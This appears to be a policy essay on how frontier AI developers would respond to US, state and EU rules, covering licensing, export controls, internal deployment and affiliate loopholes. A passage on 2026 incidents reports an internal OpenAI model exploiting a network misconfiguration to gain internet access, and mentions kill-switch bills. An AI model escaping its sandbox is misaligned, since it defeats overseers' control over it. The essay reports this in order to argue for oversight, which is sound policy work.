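An agent builder that can switch models in an afternoon has little reason to fight a rule on any single model. The companies that train the models have far more at stake, and most current rules on frontier AI apply to those companies.

### The rules in December 2026

No American federal statute requires a developer to get approval before it trains or releases a frontier model. The June 2 executive order created only the voluntary framework that OpenAI agreed to follow. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30, and some industry officials had wanted 14. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency will run classified benchmarks. Tech Policy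 Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, however, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for two of Anthropic's models.

The White House's SI Force has since gone further, giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). How much the auditors learn about unreleased models will depend on the terms of their contracts.

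Hashim and colleagues also compare three bills in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, which would not by itself cover internal deployment. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from three House members. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, is the least prescriptive. Representative Lori Trahan, who worked on it with him, has since revised it.

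The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers of frontier models by size over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, and a "very large" one has more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion, respectively. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that an auditor would check only whether a large developer follows its own safety framework, while a licensed verifier would also judge whether a very large developer's practices are adequate.

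| Rule | What triggers it | Does it cover internal deployment? | Does it count affiliates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 framework | The government and developer agree that a model is "covered" | It does not restrict it | Matters little, since firms join voluntarily |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Training above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties by size | Yes, through reports, outside verification and emergency orders | Yes, when measuring size |
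| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes, through regular risk reports to the state | Yes, when measuring revenue |
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market, with the heaviest duties above 10^25 operations | Uncertain | Matters little, since the threshold applies to each model |

New York and Illinois have laws similar to California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act ended up with California's thresholds and that Illinois's SB 315 adds mandatory outside audits. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden all three, but Hashim and colleagues report that none of the federal bills now overrides stronger state laws.

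The entry for Europe is uncertain because the AI Act's preamble excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but also says that the duties for models with systemic risk should always apply. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act's regulator could only raise the American threshold. As of May 2026, Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, so many strong models could fall outside even the bill's emergency powers.

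### Four predictions

The predictions in the table cover the leading American developers during the first two years of a control. The percentages are rough judgments.

| If the government imposed | Likeliest response | Confidence | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy orders on AI research | Developers patent less, keep their methods inside the company and go on selling access | 80% | Their patent applications on training methods hold steady or rise |
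| Export controls on models | They sell a weaker version abroad and keep the strongest for vetted customers | 75% | A leading developer goes on selling its strongest model abroad to unverified users |
| Licences to release | They apply, negotiate, and use the model internally in the meantime | 85% | Auditors find that developers leave finished models idle until the licence arrives |
| Licences to develop | They stay, apply, and fight over definitions and thresholds | 60% | A leading developer moves most of its training abroad |

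#### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act applies only to inventions that someone tries to patent, and AI developers can do without patents. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training compute and training method out of its technical report. OpenAI cited competition and safety, and no order required it to withhold these details.

The wartime firms Gross studied are the closest precedent. Those without government contracts patented less after secrecy orders, and some may have turned to trade secrets. The main difference is that an AI developer loses much less by keeping its methods secret. It can sell a model's answers for years without revealing how it trained the model, while a radio maker could hardly sell a radio without letting buyers take it apart.

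Companies would find a broader rule harder to accept. If Congress copied the Atomic Energy Act and restricted AI research whether or not anyone patented it, companies might have to keep the work from employees without clearance, which would be very disruptive for laboratories that rely heavily on foreign staff. Companies would probably bargain for exemptions, and the 80 percent figure does not apply to that case. Universities and developers that publish their weights would have the most to lose and the best reason to go to court or to the press, as Davida and Nicolai did in 1978.

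#### Export controls on models

Anthropic's response in June 2026 is the nearest precedent, but the company had only hours to comply. Under a standing rule, developers would have time to build a separate export version, as Netscape did in the 1990s. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, already came close to this arrangement.

Developers would restrict more than the law requires because they cannot tell exactly which answers it controls. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about weapons technology. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapon, although the testers built nothing to check its accuracy. Deciding whether one answer is controlled can take an expert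 hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate.

The article argues that the developer would be the exporter of such an answer, and could still face civil liability if a user had tricked the model. This is compatible with the Harvard Law Review's argument that access to a model is not an export, because that argument concerns the technology inside the model, not what the model tells people about missiles or radar.

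A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw access at any time, so its export edition is easier to police than an exported browser, which the company could not control once a customer had a copy. But foreign customers can switch to a Chinese model the same day, which gives American companies a strong motive to lobby against export controls. These companies are less likely to develop models through a foreign subsidiary, as RSA did with encryption in Australia, because a foreign team would need large amounts of American-controlled compute.

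For a company's own staff, Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. Under these plans, a company screens employees, logs how they use a model and limits access to sensitive systems. Laboratories would likely accept this readily, because they would otherwise have to lock out many of their own researchers.

#### Licences to release

The best evidence of how firms would respond to controls is how many limits they already accept without a statute. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the administration's request. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the laboratories saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". A formal licence would add published criteria and perhaps a right of appeal, which companies might prefer to private letters and phone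 calls.

Companies would also try to write the criteria. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's requirements depend on earlier steps it does not spell out. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were still arguing in September about how much power the government should have to block a release.

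Drug approval is the obvious model for a release licence, but a drug company can do little with an unapproved medicine except test it. An AI developer can use an unapproved model internally as soon as training ends, and the 85 percent figure is based mainly on this difference.

#### Licences to develop

Biologists and drug companies accepted the recombinant-DNA guidelines, and Genentech's partners designed their experiment to qualify for a less restrictive category. AI developers would probably respond similarly by staying in the country, applying for licences, and designing training runs to stay under the law's threshold or outside its definition.

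A rule based on the type of activity would be even easier to work around than a compute threshold. Some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether this includes using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or letting an agent run experiments and select the best results. If the law exempted work directed by a person, companies could have an engineer approve each step and carry on much as before.

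The main difference from the DNA case is how much a refusal would hurt a firm. The NIH soon relaxed its guidelines, but a laboratory that could not train its next model might lose its business to rivals only months behind. It would therefore be much more tempted to leave or cheat, which is why the confidence is only 60 percent.

If American developers trained less, TSMC would still make the chips, and someone else would buy them. The leakage rate would therefore depend largely on whether export controls kept those chips from foreign laboratories. Licensing AI development would work much better with chip controls than without them.

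The FRONTIER Act contains a weak version of such a licence. A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model. The penalty for not doing so is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is only about 1 percent of the yearly AI spending of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Most of the deterrence would therefore have to come from other parts of the bill, where penalties can reach $1 million a day or more.

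### Using the model inside the company

In AI, trade-secret substitution would probably take the form of internal deployment. A developer that keeps a model to itself can still sell software the model writes or use the model to design the next one, and a licensing requirement that covered only release would not prevent either.

Internal use also makes a release licence cheaper to obey. Suppose a finished model would bring in $100 million a month if released, and running it on the same chips for the company's own researchers would be worth $60 million a month. A six-month review would then cost the company $240 million (6 × $40 million) instead of $600 million. The company would comply more willingly, but the licence would protect the public only from outside users of the model.

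Companies were using strong unreleased systems by 2025. That May, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests algorithms. One of its algorithms had been scheduling work in Google's data centres for more than a year and had recovered about 0.7 percent of their computing capacity. AlphaEvolve had also cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release a model that capable for many months.

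The evidence from 2026 is mostly about accidents. In September an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet, according to Lorica. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. That month a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The coalition wants independent tests before both internal and external deployment. Although it is campaigning for regulation, the OpenAI case supports its point that a model can cause trouble before its release.

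None of these companies withheld a model to avoid needing a release licence, because no such licence existed. AlphaEvolve and the mathematics model show that withholding is practical and sometimes useful, but not how long a company would withhold a model if the state refused permission to sell it. Companies have to pay for their chips, and their investors expect revenue, so most would want to release something eventually. They would be most likely to keep a model internal permanently if the state had refused permission to release it, or if they expected a refusal.

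Legislators have begun to address internal use. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers send the government a summary of internal risks about every three months. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend internal use of a model for up to 90 days at a time if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). That bill would also require companies to build the technical means to do so.

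Emergency powers work only if officials know what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act requires a public report on a new model only when the developer deploys it, so the government would depend on the company's own summaries and, at the largest companies, on the verifier for information about unreleased models. Anthropic already gives researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Such access is the most promising check because evaluators can see which models staff are using without relying on the company's reports.

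Lorica discusses two stricter proposals. One would require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor, though he doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. The other would require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model for research. This would remove the advantage of withholding a model, but companies could never use a model for research if it was too dangerous to release, and they would have a reason to release models early. Lorica also objects that public use might not reveal the risks of giving a model access to a company's training systems.

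### Splitting the developer from the agent builder

A company could also put the model in one firm and the agent in another. Much of the industry already works this way for ordinary commercial reasons. Microsoft, for example, builds agents on OpenAI's models and held about 27 percent of the company after its October 2025 reorganisation. The main American laws put their duties on whoever trained the model, but an agent's risk comes partly from the tools and permissions its builder adds.

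Suppose firm A trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations, and firm B adds 0.3 × 10^26 of reinforcement learning to turn it into an agent. Neither firm has used 10^26 operations, but the agent took 1.1 × 10^26 in total. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives seems to cover this case, because it counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that a developer later applies to the model. Firm B would then become a frontier developer even though it did less than a third of the training.

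The size categories are easier to escape. If affiliates A and B spent $9 billion and $2 billion on AI over three years, they would together exceed the $10 billion line for very large developers, and if they also had enough revenue, A would have to hire a licensed verifier. If A had really sold B, as Huawei sold Honor, A would need only the ordinary audit. But the bill requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement when it transfers ownership of a frontier model, so officials would at least hear of a sale that included the model.

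The definition of an affiliate also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Each of its three tests refers to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the definition would cover a subsidiary of a company's subsidiary but not a subsidiary that the company owns directly. A court would probably reject that reading because it defeats the purpose of counting affiliates. California's law avoids the problem by covering both direct and indirect control.

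A third gap is in the bill's definition of "deploy", which covers making a model available to a third party but does not specify whether an affiliate is a third party. If it is not, a laboratory could give an unreleased model to a sister company, which could run it as agents that do accounting or write software for paying customers. Because the customers would receive only the finished work, the two companies could argue that they had not deployed the model.

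Legislators could close these gaps without naming any company:

- Count all the training that went into a model, whoever did it.
- Treat firms as affiliates if one controls the other directly, indirectly or by contract.
- Treat an agent's work for outside customers as deployment of the model behind it.

A draft statute by Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, uses a related method. It would count a developer's monthly users across similar products and across affiliates under common control, so a company could not get below the 25-million-user threshold by dividing its customers among several apps.

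Control by contract is the hardest of the three to define. A small firm that rents a model and follows the developer's terms of use is a customer, but a firm that works only for one laboratory, on its instructions, is more like a department of that laboratory. Too broad a definition could give thousands of small agent builders the duties of a frontier laboratory. One compromise would be to look at which firm can change the agent's permissions and switch it off, since that firm is best placed to prevent harm.

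### How far the precedents carry

The predictions rest partly on averages, such as estimates of carbon leakage, and averages are a poor guide to what a handful of companies would do. Stan, citing Reuters, names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of moving its training abroad, the chance that at least one would move would be 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 percent. But their decisions are not independent. Anthropic's shutdown probably made OpenAI more cautious about GPT-5.6 Sol, and the first company to leave or refuse might similarly influence the others.

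Companies that have spent tens of billions of dollars on American data centres would lose a great deal by leaving, which makes compliance more likely. But if they responded as factories did to pollution rules, a strict licence could have little visible effect on their existing sites while they built new ones in the Gulf.

The government's dependence on the laboratories partly resembles its dependence on wartime contractors, but it could choose among many radio makers then, and only a few companies can supply a frontier model now. Washington lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days. Anthropic's concessions help explain this, but officials also wanted defenders of important computer systems to have Mythos 5 back. If a control deprives the state of something it needs, officials will be inclined to grant exceptions. Firms may then find bargaining more profitable than the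 other responses. This supports the predictions about releases but suggests that the controls would be weaker than they look on paper.

The precedents give the least guidance on agents that speed up AI research. Kongsberg's computers helped shape propellers but did not help Kongsberg design better computers. If an unreleased agent let a laboratory do research 1.5 times as fast, the laboratory would make nine months of progress during a six-month review. If the agent added only 1 percent, similar to what AlphaEvolve saved in training time, the laboratory would gain about two days. Depending on the size of the speedup, a release licence could therefore be a modest safeguard or could widen the gap between what a company has and what the public knows about.

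Faster research would also change which controls work. Rules on technical help and foreign staff would matter less if agents did more of the engineering, and a laboratory with fewer essential employees could move them more easily. It would need even more chips, so controls on compute would become more important. Verifiers could measure how much each new model speeds up research by comparing a laboratory's pace before and after it began using the model internally. The companies may already have this data, but neither the state laws nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act specifically requires them to publish it.
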